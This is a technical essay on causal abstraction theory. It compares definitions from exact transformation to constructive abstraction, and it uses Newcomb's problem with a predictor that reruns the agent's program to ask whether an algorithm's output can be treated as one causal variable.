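# Can an Algorithm's Output Be a Single Causal Variable? Conditions from Causal Abstraction

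## Causal models, programs and the two-run example

Causal abstraction is a theory that gives conditions under which a coarse model of a system correctly summarises what causes what in a detailed model of the same system. Scientists often move between such levels. In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), a political scientist may study an election voter by voter or through blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers. Human behaviour can likewise be explained in terms of neurons firing or in terms of beliefs and desires.

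An algorithm's return value is a stranger candidate for a coarse variable than a voting bloc. Programmers talk about "the output of f" in the singular even when a thousand machines are running f at once. If all the machines start from the same input and none of them breaks down, their outputs agree, so we might want to represent them all with one variable and ask what would have happened had it taken another value. Whether a causal model may contain such a variable depends on what a causal model is and on what "the output of f" refers to, which is not obvious.

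### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each, and equations. Some variables are exogenous, which means their values come from outside the model. A complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables is called a *context*. Every other variable is endogenous and has exactly one equation, which gives its value as a function of other variables.

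A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), shows the idea with only two endogenous variables. Let *Flame* run from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and *Meat* from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The equations, slightly simplified, are:

- Flame = Gas × Igniter
- Meat = Flame × MeatOn

If the gas is on high (3), someone has pressed the igniter (1) and there is meat on the grill (1), the equations have a single solution, Flame = 3 and Meat = 3. The solution is unique because the model is acyclic, which means the variables can be ordered so that each one's equation uses only earlier variables, and their values computed in that order. Beckers and Halpern write M(u) for the solution of a model M in context u.

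Interventions distinguish a causal model from ordinary algebra. A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose someone replaces the gas flame with a kerosene fire that burns low regardless of the gas setting. In the model, Flame = 1 replaces the equation for Flame. The new solution has Meat = 1, so the steak comes out rare, while Gas stays at 3. If someone instead swaps the steak for a rare one from the kitchen, that sets Meat to 1, but the flame stays high. Intervening on a variable can change the variables that depend on it, but not the ones it depends on.

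This is why the direction of an equation matters. With meat on the grill, "Meat = Flame" and "Flame = Meat" have the same solutions, so watching the undisturbed grill can't distinguish them, but they imply opposite conclusions about the rare steak from the kitchen.

An intervention can also fix several variables at once. The notation M(u, Y ← y) stands for the solution in context u after setting the variables in Y to the values y. Following Rubenstein and colleagues, Beckers and Halpern also give each model a set of *allowed* interventions, the ones someone cares about, perhaps because that person controls those variables. The set matters because a coarse model can be a correct summary relative to one set of allowed interventions and a wrong one relative to a larger set.

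Two endogenous variables can agree in every context even though neither affects the other. For example, two lamps on the same wall switch are either both on or both off. They agree because the switch appears in both of their equations. An intervention on one lamp, such as unscrewing its bulb while both are on, breaks the agreement because the other lamp stays lit. Two machines running the same program on the same input are much like these lamps.

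### Programs as causal models

A short program without loops is nearly a structural causal model. Each line computes a variable's value from the values of earlier variables. Cheney (2010) points out in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* that one can also read an acyclic causal graph as straight-line code. The model's variables are the program's intermediate values, and solving the model means running the program.

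The causal reading also lets us intervene on values inside a program. Cheney gives the example of a program that computes g(z) / ((x² − 1)y). At x = 1 and y = 0 it fails because it divides by zero, and changing only x or only y does not help because the denominator is still zero. Someone who could only change inputs and watch outputs would have to guess that x and y need to change together. Holding the denominator at a nonzero value, which is a hard intervention on an intermediate variable, reveals the problem at once.

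Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a similar example, a small circuit with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. Gate B1 outputs 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and a final gate, C, compares B1 and B2. On the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. If an intervention holds B2 at 1, C becomes 1, while A3 and A4 keep their values. For a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape), the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at one symbol so that the machine cannot rewrite it.

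When a program rewrites its variables, intervening on it can have different effects from intervening on a set of equations. Icard shows this in *From Programs to Causal Models*, which defines an intervention on a program as holding a variable fixed throughout the computation. In his example, Alf is in trouble and two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each help only if the other is not already helping. The program checks whether Cam is on the way and, because Cam is not, records an intention for Bea to go. It then checks whether Bea is on the way and, because Bea is not, records an intention for Cam to go. It acts on the intentions only after both checks, so both neighbours go. If "Bea goes" is held at 1 from the start, the second check shows that Bea is on the way, and Cam stays at home. This cannot happen in a structural causal model. If setting Alf's trouble to 1 already results in Bea going,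 then also setting "Bea goes" to 1 changes nothing further.

The discrepancy arises because the same name, "Bea goes", is used for two values, 0 early in the run and 1 at the end. It disappears if each value gets its own variable with the timing made explicit, "Bea is on the way at the first check" and "Bea goes in the end". This is little trouble for the return value of a program that halts, since the program returns only once.

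One also cannot always determine a program's causal structure from its code. Icard proves that no procedure decides, for every program and every pair of its variables, whether one directly influences the other. A search will find a dependence if there is one, but it may never end if there is none. This limit does not affect the small examples that follow, whose equations are given in full, but it is a reason not to assume that someone could tell how two large programs work by inspecting them.

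### Function, algorithm and run

"The output of f" can mean the value of a mathematical function, the value an algorithm returns, or what one machine physically produced on one occasion. Ignoring these differences is harmless in ordinary speech, but here they determine what an intervention on the output could be.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses the output of its own decision function. One of its examples is the sum 6288 + 1048. As a mathematical function, addition assigns 7336 to this pair of numbers by logical necessity. A function in this sense is a pairing of inputs with outputs, with no intermediate steps and no mechanism that someone could override.

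An algorithm is a way of getting from input to output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. To add 6288 and 1048, the schoolbook method adds the columns from right to left and carries. Another method starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times. Both return 7336, but only the schoolbook method has a variable for the first carry. If that carry is held at 0, the schoolbook method returns 7326. The question "what would the result have been without the carry?" therefore makes sense only for the schoolbook method. Geiger and colleagues argue that a description that only matches inputs to outputs is not yet a computational model in their sense, because it contains nothing to treat causally. They do not define exactly what an algorithm is, and work instead from familiar cases (Turing machines, Python programs, neural networks). In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023)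 place algorithms at the middle level of the vision scientist David Marr's hierarchy, above the physical details and below the bare input–output behaviour.

A *run* is one physical execution of an algorithm, on one machine at one time. Its output is an event, such as certain segments of a display lighting up in Paris at noon. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, both working on 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. But if a cosmic ray strikes one calculator's circuits and changes its display, the other calculator still shows 7336, and the sum of the two numbers is still 7336. Hard interventions on a run's output represent events of this kind.

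So a run's output is clearly a causal variable, but it is not obvious that a function's value at a given input is one. The algorithm's return value is harder to classify. In a model of the algorithm alone, it is an ordinary variable whose equation we can replace. But that model describes every machine that runs the algorithm, and when there are two such machines, it is unclear what replacing the equation does to each.

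### Newcomb's problem with two runs

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, illustrates the difficulty. In the usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. One argument favours taking both boxes because the contents are already settled and, whatever they are, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The opposing argument is that agents who take only the opaque box can expect to find it full, while those who take both can expect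 to find it empty.

Most statements of the problem don't specify how the predictor predicts the choice. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that a reliable predictor must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, comes to a similar view of near-perfect prediction. A person's choice might depend on whether some memory surfaces at the right moment, or whether a pencil lead breaks mid-calculation, and only a detailed simulation would include such events. Neal doubts that a sufficiently exact simulation is possible for every human being. There is no such obstacle for a program on a digital computer. The predictor can copy the program's state, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and read off the answer before the original has begun to deliberate.

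Neal sets this version aside as a different problem from the one about people. For causal abstraction it is the more useful of the two, because every dependence in it is explicit. Call the agent's program f and its input x. The input contains everything the program has to go on, and it is the same in both runs, so nothing in it reveals which run is which. Let P be the output of the predictor's run and A the output of the agent's own run. The low-level model, the detailed one, then has x as its context and four equations:

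- P = f(x)
- A = f(x)
- Box = $1,000,000 if P is "one box", and $0 otherwise
- Payoff = Box, plus $1,000 if A is "two boxes"

P affects the payoff through the opaque box, and A affects it directly. Neither P nor A appears in the other's equation. They are the two lamps on one switch, with x as the switch. Each combination of values for P and A has its own payoff:

| P (predictor's run) | A (agent's run) | Opaque box | Payoff |
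|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | two boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| two boxes | one box | $0 | $0 |
| two boxes | two boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If nobody intervenes and both machines work, both runs compute f(x), so only the first and last rows can occur. The middle rows require an intervention or a fault with the same effect. A *single-run intervention* sets the output of one run and lets the other run's equation determine its output. A *joint intervention* sets both outputs to the same value.

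The same choice has very different effects on the payoff under the two kinds of intervention. Changing A alone from "one box" to "two boxes" raises the payoff by $1,000, whatever the value of P. Changing P alone in the same way lowers it by $1,000,000, and changing both lowers it by $999,000.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, draw the same distinction between two arguments for taking one box. In the first, the agent does not know whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation, and its choice influences either the act or the prediction, never both. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. In the second, the agent determines the logical fact of what it chooses, which influences both the act and the prediction,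 so taking one box is better by the full $999,000. Both arguments recommend the same choice, but the first does not require the two runs to share a single variable, so the recommendation alone is no evidence that they do.

The proposal replaces P and A with a single variable F, "the output of f". The high-level (coarse) model then has two equations: F = f(x), and Payoff = $1,000,000 if F is "one box" and $1,000 if F is "two boxes". In every context, this model correctly describes what happens when nobody intervenes. It is also simpler and fits the way people talk about the program.

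The high-level model's treatment of interventions is much less clear. Suppose that f(x) is in fact "one box", and consider setting F to "two boxes". In the high-level model, the payoff becomes $1,000. If an engineer overrides only the agent's machine, the payoff is $1,001,000. If the engineer overrides only the predictor's machine, it is $0. The engineer must override both to get the $1,000 that the high-level model requires. Beckers and Halpern warn against merging three variables into their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, and the same problem arises here. In the middle rows of the table, the two runs disagree, so it is not obvious that F has a value.

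Can a single variable F replace P and A, and what would it mean to set F? If we allow only joint interventions on P and A, the middle rows never come up, but we would have to justify excluding the engineer's single override. Even a joint intervention acts on two machines and does not change the value of the mathematical function at x.

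## Definitions of causal abstraction, from exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The coarse model of Newcomb's problem, with its single variable F, agrees with the detailed model except when an intervention overrides only one of the machines. Whether the coarse model still counts as an abstraction depends on which interventions the two models must agree on, and on what agreement means when one model has more variables than the other. Beckers and Halpern give five increasingly strict definitions of abstraction, which differ on these two points. They argue for most of the stricter definitions using pairs of models that satisfy the looser one but, in their view, should not count as abstractions.

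### Exact transformation

The loosest definition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017). It applies to probabilistic models, which are structural causal models with a probability distribution over contexts. Each context determines one outcome, which is a value for every endogenous variable, so the distribution over contexts gives a distribution over outcomes. An intervention changes the outcomes that contexts determine, and therefore the distribution over outcomes. Pr_L[i] is the distribution over low-level outcomes under the intervention i, and Pr_H[j] is the distribution over high-level outcomes under j.

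Two functions connect the models. The *state map* τ takes each low-level outcome to a high-level one, and the *intervention map* ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)]

Here τ(Pr_L[i]) is the distribution we get by drawing low-level outcomes from Pr_L[i] and applying τ to each.

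The two sides of the equation are two ways to compute a high-level prediction from a low-level intervention. On the left, we intervene in the low-level model, solve it, and map the result to the high level. On the right, we map the intervention to the high level, perform it in the high-level model, and solve that model. The models are consistent if the two resulting distributions are always the same.

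Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters and a campaign that can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. In place of the individual votes, the high-level model has the three group totals, G1, G2 and G3, and the winner. If the campaign airs the first advertisement, we can work out the 99 votes and add them up by group, or set the advertisement variable in the high-level model and read off the totals. With a suitable distribution over the high-level contexts, the answers agree. The low-level model allows interventions only on the advertisements. This restriction matters because it is unclear what setting a single vote would correspond to in the high-level model.

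Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. It must be surjective, which means that every allowed high-level intervention is the image of at least one low-level intervention. Anyone who knows how to carry out the low-level interventions physically can therefore carry out every high-level one in some way. It must also preserve order. One intervention extends another if it does the same thing and more, as removing both light bulbs from a room extends removing only the first. If one low-level intervention extends another, its image must extend or equal the other's image. We can then reason at the high level about doing one thing and then adding another. But ω need not be one-to-one, and usually it should not be, because a coarse model is simpler partly by ignoring differences between interventions. Those differences can matter, since diets that raise total cholesterol equally can have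 opposite effects on heart disease.

### Uniform transformation

Beckers and Halpern object that, with a clever choice of distributions, two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. For example, take the gas grill and a model of an election. Suppose the only allowed intervention is the empty one, which changes nothing. Suppose also that a single context in each model has probability 1, so that the grill certainly ends up with Flame = 3 and Meat = 3, and the proposition certainly passes with 60 votes. Now let τ map every state of the grill to the election result with 60 votes. Applying τ to the grill's outcome gives 60 votes with certainty, as does the election model itself, so the election model is an exact transformation of the grill. A constant map in the other direction makes the grill an exact transformation of the election.

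They argue that the problem arises because an exact transformation does not constrain the high-level model in contexts with probability zero. They therefore call the high-level model a *uniform transformation* of the low-level model if, for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes it an exact transformation.

This turns out to be equivalent to a condition that does not mention probability. There must be a function τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i,

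τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

We can solve the low-level model in context u under intervention i and map the result up, or we can map the context and the intervention up and solve the high-level model. The two results now have to agree case by case.

An example with two lamps shows what the stricter condition excludes. In the low-level model each lamp has its own switch, so X1 = U1 and X2 = U2. In the high-level model the second lamp copies the first, so X1 = U1 and X2 = X1. τ leaves the states unchanged, and the empty intervention is again the only one allowed. If both switches are certain to be on, both lamps are on in either model, and the copying model is an exact transformation of the independent one. But under another distribution, there may be some chance that one switch is on and the other off. The copying model has no context that produces this outcome, so it is not a uniform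 transformation of the independent model.

A constant τ satisfies uniformity even for Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models, which they say uniformity also excludes. If τ_U sends every grill context to the one election context that yields 60 votes, the equation holds in every grill context. The constant map fails only once τ must reach every high-level state, a requirement they add in their next definition.

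### τ-abstraction

An argument against uniform transformations uses the same two lamp models with more interventions. The copying model now allows X1 ← 0 and X1 ← 1, while the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to 0 or both to 1. The map τ is again the identity, and ω pairs "set X1 to x" with "set both to x". After any allowed intervention, both variables equal x in both models, whatever the context. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the copying model.

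The result depends on which interventions the allowed lists leave out. The independent model's list excludes setting X1 alone, which would show that X2 does not change with it. The list also excludes the empty intervention, under which the two lamps could differ. Permitting only joint interventions on P and A hides the same kind of difference.

Beckers and Halpern accept that the models behave alike under these interventions, but they see no reason for ω to map X1 ← 0 to a different intervention when τ maps every state to itself. They conclude that we should not be free to choose ω separately, so they derive it from τ.

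The derivation of ω_τ from τ compares sets of compatible states. A state is compatible with an intervention if the variables have the values the intervention sets, whether or not any context produces that state. Applying τ to every low-level state compatible with X ← x gives a set of high-level states. If this is exactly the set of states compatible with a high-level intervention Y ← y, then ω_τ(X ← x) is Y ← y. At most one high-level intervention meets this condition, and if none does, ω_τ is undefined on X ← x.

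In the voting example, suppose someone sets all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them in favour. The compatible states all have G1 = 20 and include every combination of the other high-level variables, so ω_τ maps this intervention to G1 ← 20. If someone sets only the third voter's vote, to "in favour", then G1 can be anything from 1 to 33. No hard intervention on the group model matches that set, because setting G1 would leave only one value and leaving it alone would leave all 34. ω_τ is therefore undefined for this intervention.

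In the lamp example τ is the identity, so ω_τ is too. It maps X1 ← 0 to itself, an intervention the independent model does not allow, so the two models no longer count as equivalent.

A derived ω still allows some odd cases. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the high-level model is richer than the low-level one. The example takes any model and adds a variable X\* that affects all the others. When X\* = 1, the original equations apply, and when X\* = 0, the variables behave in some arbitrary way. Let τ map each state of the original model to the same state with X\* = 1 added. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, because we can always assign probability zero to X\* = 0. But half of its states, those with X\* = 0, correspond to nothing in the model it is supposed to summarise.

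The remedy is to require that τ be surjective. The high-level model is a *τ-abstraction* of the low-level model if:

- τ is surjective, so every high-level state is the image of some low-level state
- there is a surjective context map τ_U for which the two routes agree in every context and under every allowed intervention, with ω_τ as the intervention map
- the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images of the allowed low-level ones

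Beckers and Halpern expected that two different models would not be abstractions of each other. Their definition does not guarantee this, as an example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows. The low-level model has one variable with four values, and the high-level model describes it with two binary variables, like the numbers 0 to 3 written in binary. If the allowed interventions set the whole number in the first model and both digits in the second, the two-digit model is a τ-abstraction of the four-valued one, and the inverse map gives a τ-abstraction in the other direction.

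### Strong τ-abstraction

The definition of τ-abstraction leaves open which interventions to allow, and a narrow choice can make agreement between the models easy to achieve. A *strong τ-abstraction* is a τ-abstraction in which the allowed low-level interventions are all those on which ω_τ is defined, and their images under ω_τ include every possible hard intervention on the high-level model.

Under strong abstraction, the relation between the four-valued model and the model with two binary digits again holds in only one direction. The four-valued model is a strong abstraction of the two-digit model, because every intervention on its variable sets the whole number, and setting both digits does the same. The converse fails because no intervention on the four-valued variable sets one digit and leaves the other free.

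Being strong is a lot to ask, however, and some useful abstractions are not. Beckers and Halpern's main example is an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are its velocity V, height H and mass M, each with its own exogenous variable. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy K and potential energy P (not to be confused with the predictor's output), with

τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh)

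If an intervention sets only the mass, M ← 2, we can still get any pair of energies by choosing a suitable velocity and height. The states compatible with the intervention therefore map onto every high-level state, so ω_τ takes M ← 2 to the empty intervention. The same is true of M ← 1 and any other positive mass.

But changing the mass does change the energies. In the context where velocity, height and mass are all 1, setting the mass to 1 gives K = 0.5 and P = 9.81, while setting it to 2 gives K = 1 and P = 19.62. Both interventions map to the empty high-level intervention, and the context maps to a single high-level context, so the high-level model can produce only one pair of energies. No choice of τ_U can therefore match both results, and the energy model is not a strong abstraction.

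Setting kinetic energy alone leads to a similar problem. We can set K to 2 with velocity 2 and mass 1, or with velocity 1 and mass 4. In both cases, the height's own equation still determines it, but if the height is 1, the potential energy is 9.81 in the first case and 39.24 in the second. Setting the kinetic energy to 2 while leaving the potential energy alone therefore does not have one definite effect.

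Kinetic and potential energy are useful variables, and Beckers and Halpern keep them by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. Setting all three fixes both energies, so intervening and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then intervening, and the energy model is a τ-abstraction. Under this restriction, one can no longer intervene on one energy at a time.

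Sometimes setting one high-level variable restricts the values another can take, so the two cannot be intervened on independently. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a high-level model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, raise a similar problem with the ideal gas law, where it is hard to say what it would mean to change the temperature of a gas while its pressure and volume stay constant.

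### Constructive abstraction

A *constructive abstraction*, the kind that Beckers and Halpern expect to arise most often in practice, is a strong τ-abstraction in which τ determines each high-level variable's value from a separate group of low-level variables, called a *cell*. So τ splits into functions τ_1, …, τ_n, one per high-level variable. There may be one more cell for low-level variables that the high-level model ignores. In the voting example, the cells are the three groups of voters, the vote count, and each advertisement on its own.

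Because the cells are separate, part of the definition of strong abstraction holds automatically. We can set a high-level variable to y by setting its whole cell to any values that τ_i maps to y. The other cells remain free, so the image under ω_τ is exactly the desired intervention. The same method works for any combination of high-level variables. We still have to check that the two routes agree. Beckers and colleagues therefore restate the definition as τ-abstraction plus two requirements, that τ splits in this way and that the model allows every low-level intervention on which ω_τ is defined.

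An example from Rubenstein and colleagues, which Beckers and Halpern rework, shows what agreement takes. Let there be n causes X_1, …, X_n and m effects Y_1, …, Y_m, with

Y_i = a_i1 X_1 + … + a_in X_n + V_i

where V_i is exogenous. The high-level model has just two variables, the average cause and the average effect. Adding up all the effects, we find that X_j contributes X_j times the sum of its coefficients, a_1j + … + a_mj. If this sum is the same number a for every cause, then

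average Y = (an/m) × average X + average V

The average effect then depends only on the average of the causes, so how an intervention distributes a given total among them makes no difference.

If the sums differ, the model fails. Suppose Y = X_1 − X_2. The settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) both set the average cause to 1, but Y is 2 in one case and −2 in the other, so no equation for the average effect can fit both. A partition into cells, though easy to find, therefore guarantees little by itself. It is harder to ensure that all settings of a cell with the same high-level value have the same high-level effects.

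Beckers and Halpern report that all three applications in Rubenstein and colleagues are constructive abstractions: averaging, leaving variables out of a model, and replacing a process that changes over time with its eventual equilibrium. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) also uses constructive abstraction for neural networks. Networks are deterministic, which makes the definitions considerably simpler.

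### Are all strong abstractions constructive?

Every constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps with "a few minor technical conditions", which they did not specify. If they were right, anyone who wanted every high-level intervention to make sense would have to find a separate cell for each high-level variable.

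Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, argued that the conjecture is probably wrong. His first example was a fluid, which can be described particle by particle or by the density of mass and momentum at each point in space. Because particles move, the high-level variable for a point in space does not correspond to a fixed set of particle variables. In the comments, a researcher working with Eberhardt asked for a worked-out counterexample. The researcher had also thought the conjecture obviously false, but all the attempted counterexamples had turned out either not to be strong abstractions or to contain a causal cycle. Wentworth then withdrew the fluid example, which he had found was not a τ-abstraction, and proposed another.

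The new low-level model has variables X_1, …, X_n, a random permutation σ that scrambles them, and variables Y_i = g(X_σ(i), U_i), where the U_i are independent noise terms with the same distribution. The high-level model omits the permutation, so Z_i = g(X_i, noise). The map τ uses σ to put the Y's back in order, so every Z depends on σ and the Z's do not have separate cells. Wentworth was "pretty sure" that this was a strong abstraction, doubted that any other τ would make it constructive, and invited readers to find a flaw. The discussion contains no reply to the example.

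The example fails Beckers and Halpern's definition, which compares individual contexts, but it is easy to repair. Setting σ alone leaves every high-level state possible, so ω_τ maps it to the empty intervention, as it did with the mass of the falling object. But the noise terms belong to the Y's, so a different permutation gives Z_1 a different noise term. In a fixed context, setting σ can therefore change Z_1 without any high-level intervention. The difference vanishes when averaged over the noise, so the example passes a test that compares distributions, as Wentworth's setup does.

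The example works without the noise. Its smallest version has two binary inputs, X1 and X2, two memory slots, Y1 and Y2, and a binary pointer, S. The context sets X1, X2 and S. If S = 0, Y1 stores X1 and Y2 stores X2. If S = 1, Y1 stores X2 and Y2 stores X1. The high-level model keeps X1 and X2 and has two results, Z1 = X1 and Z2 = X2. The map τ uses S to select the slot from which to read each result.

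| Low-level intervention | Compatible values of Z1 and Z2 | Image under ω_τ |
|---|---|---|
| S ← 1 | all four combinations | empty intervention |
| S ← 0 and Y1 ← 1 | Z1 = 1, Z2 free | Z1 ← 1 |
| S ← 1 and Y1 ← 1 | Z2 = 1, Z1 free | Z2 ← 1 |
| Y1 ← 1 | at least one of them is 1 | undefined |
| Y1 ← 0 and Y2 ← 1 | one is 0 and the other is 1 | undefined |
| Y1 ← 1 and Y2 ← 1 | both are 1 | Z1 ← 1 and Z2 ← 1 |

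Whenever ω_τ is defined for a low-level intervention, performing that intervention and then applying τ gives the same result as performing the corresponding high-level intervention. Moving the pointer moves the stored values with it, so the results stay the same. Setting the pointer and one slot fixes one result and leaves the other equal to its input. We can perform every high-level intervention by setting the pointer, the right slots, and optionally the inputs, so the high-level model is a strong abstraction. Both models are acyclic.

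No other state map makes it constructive. Each result has to respond to an input, and only the slots respond to anything in the low-level model, so each result's cell must contain exactly one slot. The cells of the high-level X1 and X2 must then come from the low-level X1, X2 and S. They take at least two of these three variables, so at least one result's cell contains only a slot. A slot's content depends on all three variables, but the result has to match a single high-level input whose cell contains at most two of them, so the slot alone cannot match that input.

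So the conjecture is false unless the unspecified technical conditions exclude cases like this one, and it isn't clear that such a condition would be minor. Programs often store a value in different places at different times and use a pointer to record its location. A strong abstraction can track the value as it moves, but a constructive abstraction needs a fixed set of low-level variables for it.

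Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, also describe examples that they regard as strong but not constructive, though they use a broader notion of strong abstraction than Beckers and Halpern do. For example, two concepts in a neural network may correspond to perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons, such as the sum and the difference of two activations. Englberger and Dhami's framework allows interventions along these directions, which change one concept without the other. Hard interventions on the neurons can't do this, because setting one neuron leaves both concepts dependent on the other neuron, and setting both neurons fixes both concepts. The example is therefore not strong in Beckers and Halpern's terms.

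### Definitions in terms of graphs

A different line of work starts from the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it. A *cluster graph* groups the variables and draws an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. It also marks pairs of groups that share a hidden common cause, and it must not contain a cycle. It does not specify how to summarise the values within a group.

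*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) proves that cluster graphs match a particular class of abstractions defined by state maps. In these abstractions, the two routes agree, every low-level variable belongs to a group, and each group's high-level variable has a distinct value for every combination of its members' values. A high-level variable for the group of P and A would therefore have four possible values, two of them for disagreement, while F has only two.

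Requiring every variable to belong to a group can cause problems. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, smoking and air pollution both lead to tar deposits in the lungs, which in turn lead to lung cancer and shortness of breath. We cannot measure the tar and want to leave it out. If we group it with one of the causes, we can no longer intervene on smoking and pollution separately. If we group it with one of the effects, that effect appears to cause the other. Schooltink and Zennaro introduce partial cluster graphs, which can omit a variable. An arrow in these graphs stands for any path through omitted variables, and a mark between two variables shows that they share an omitted cause, so the graph still shows that cancer and breathlessness are correlated.

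They also connect these results to constructive abstraction, provided that every combination of low-level values arises in some context. The two-run model does not meet this condition because P and A agree in every context.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers still don't agree on which definition suits which situation. In their own framework, which covers most of these definitions, the definitions differ mainly in the direction in which they map interventions. An exact transformation starts from particular low-level interventions and maps each one that has an image to a high-level intervention. Constructive abstraction is easier to understand in the other direction, from a high-level variable to the cell of low-level variables that one has to set as a whole. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter version in which the models must agree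 equation by equation as well as in their overall response to interventions. Englberger and Dhami's definition, as corrected by Lorenz and Tull, is equivalent to this stricter version.

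## When low-level interventions combine into one intervention on a high-level variable

In a constructive abstraction, setting a high-level variable means setting every variable in its cell. To set F to "two boxes", an engineer has to override both the predictor's machine and the agent's, so one intervention in the high-level model corresponds to two low-level interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) gives a test for whether a collection of low-level operations can be treated as settings of a single variable. The test depends only on how the operations combine when performed in sequence, not on what they do physically.

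### Two laws of setting variables

We can treat an intervention as a function that takes a causal model and returns an altered one. Composing two interventions means applying one and then applying the other to the result. Hard interventions on single variables obey two laws:

- Order law: if two interventions set different variables, their order does not matter. Setting P and then A gives the same model as setting A and then P.
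- Cancelling law: if two interventions set the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one. Setting P to "one box" and then to "two boxes" is the same as just setting it to "two boxes".

Many ways of changing a system break these laws, even though the laws seem obvious. For example, turning a dial ten degrees clockwise adds to any earlier turn instead of overriding it.

An *intervention algebra* is a set of operations that combine exactly as hard interventions on some set of variables do. Geiger and colleagues' representation theorem shows that the two laws are enough to produce this structure. The theorem applies to any collection of basic operations sorted into groups, where operations from different groups obey the order law and operations from the same group obey the cancelling law. If two sequences of operations count as equivalent only when these laws make them so, the result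 is an intervention algebra with one variable for each group, and the group's members are that variable's values.

The proof simplifies any sequence of operations by deleting each one that is followed later by another from the same group, then sorting the rest by group. At most one operation per group remains, so the result can be read as a list of variables with one value each, which is what a hard intervention is. Two sequences are equivalent exactly when they reduce to the same list. Assignment statements in a programming language, such as "let x be 5", have the same structure, and Geiger and colleagues note that every intervention algebra can be represented by such assignments.

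Joint interventions on P and A pass the test. Setting both runs to "one box" and then both to "two boxes" leaves only the second setting in force, and fixing the contents of the opaque box before or after a joint intervention gives the same result. Joint interventions therefore behave like settings of one variable with two values. Single-run interventions do not fit into the same group. If we set both runs to "two boxes" and then A alone to "one box", P stays at "two boxes", so the second operation cancels only half of the first. Single-run interventions can't form a separate group either, because the order of these two operations matters, and reversing it leaves both runs at "two boxes". The laws do not determine whether we may leave the single-run interventions out.

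### Editing a mechanism

A variable's *mechanism* is the function that computes its value. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant. A *soft intervention* replaces it with another function, which may still depend on other variables. An *interventional* takes the old mechanism and returns a new one, which can depend on the old one. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, use the older name "parametric interventions" for the same operations.

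Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X is greater than 5. A hard intervention might make Y true whatever X is. A soft intervention might make Y true if X is at most 5. An interventional might negate Y's mechanism, whatever it is. Applied once, the soft intervention and the interventional have the same result. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original model.

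Negation therefore breaks the cancelling law, which requires negating twice to have the same effect as negating once. It flips a variable instead of setting it to a fixed value, so no choice of variables can turn negations into hard interventions.

Interventionals in general are even less orderly, since they include every function from models to models with the same variables. Suppose one interventional negates Y's mechanism and sets X to 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true, so the altered model has no solution. Applying the interventional again gives a model with two solutions. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues informally describe the interventionals in an intervention algebra as the modular ones, meaning that we can perform one without disturbing the results of the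 others.
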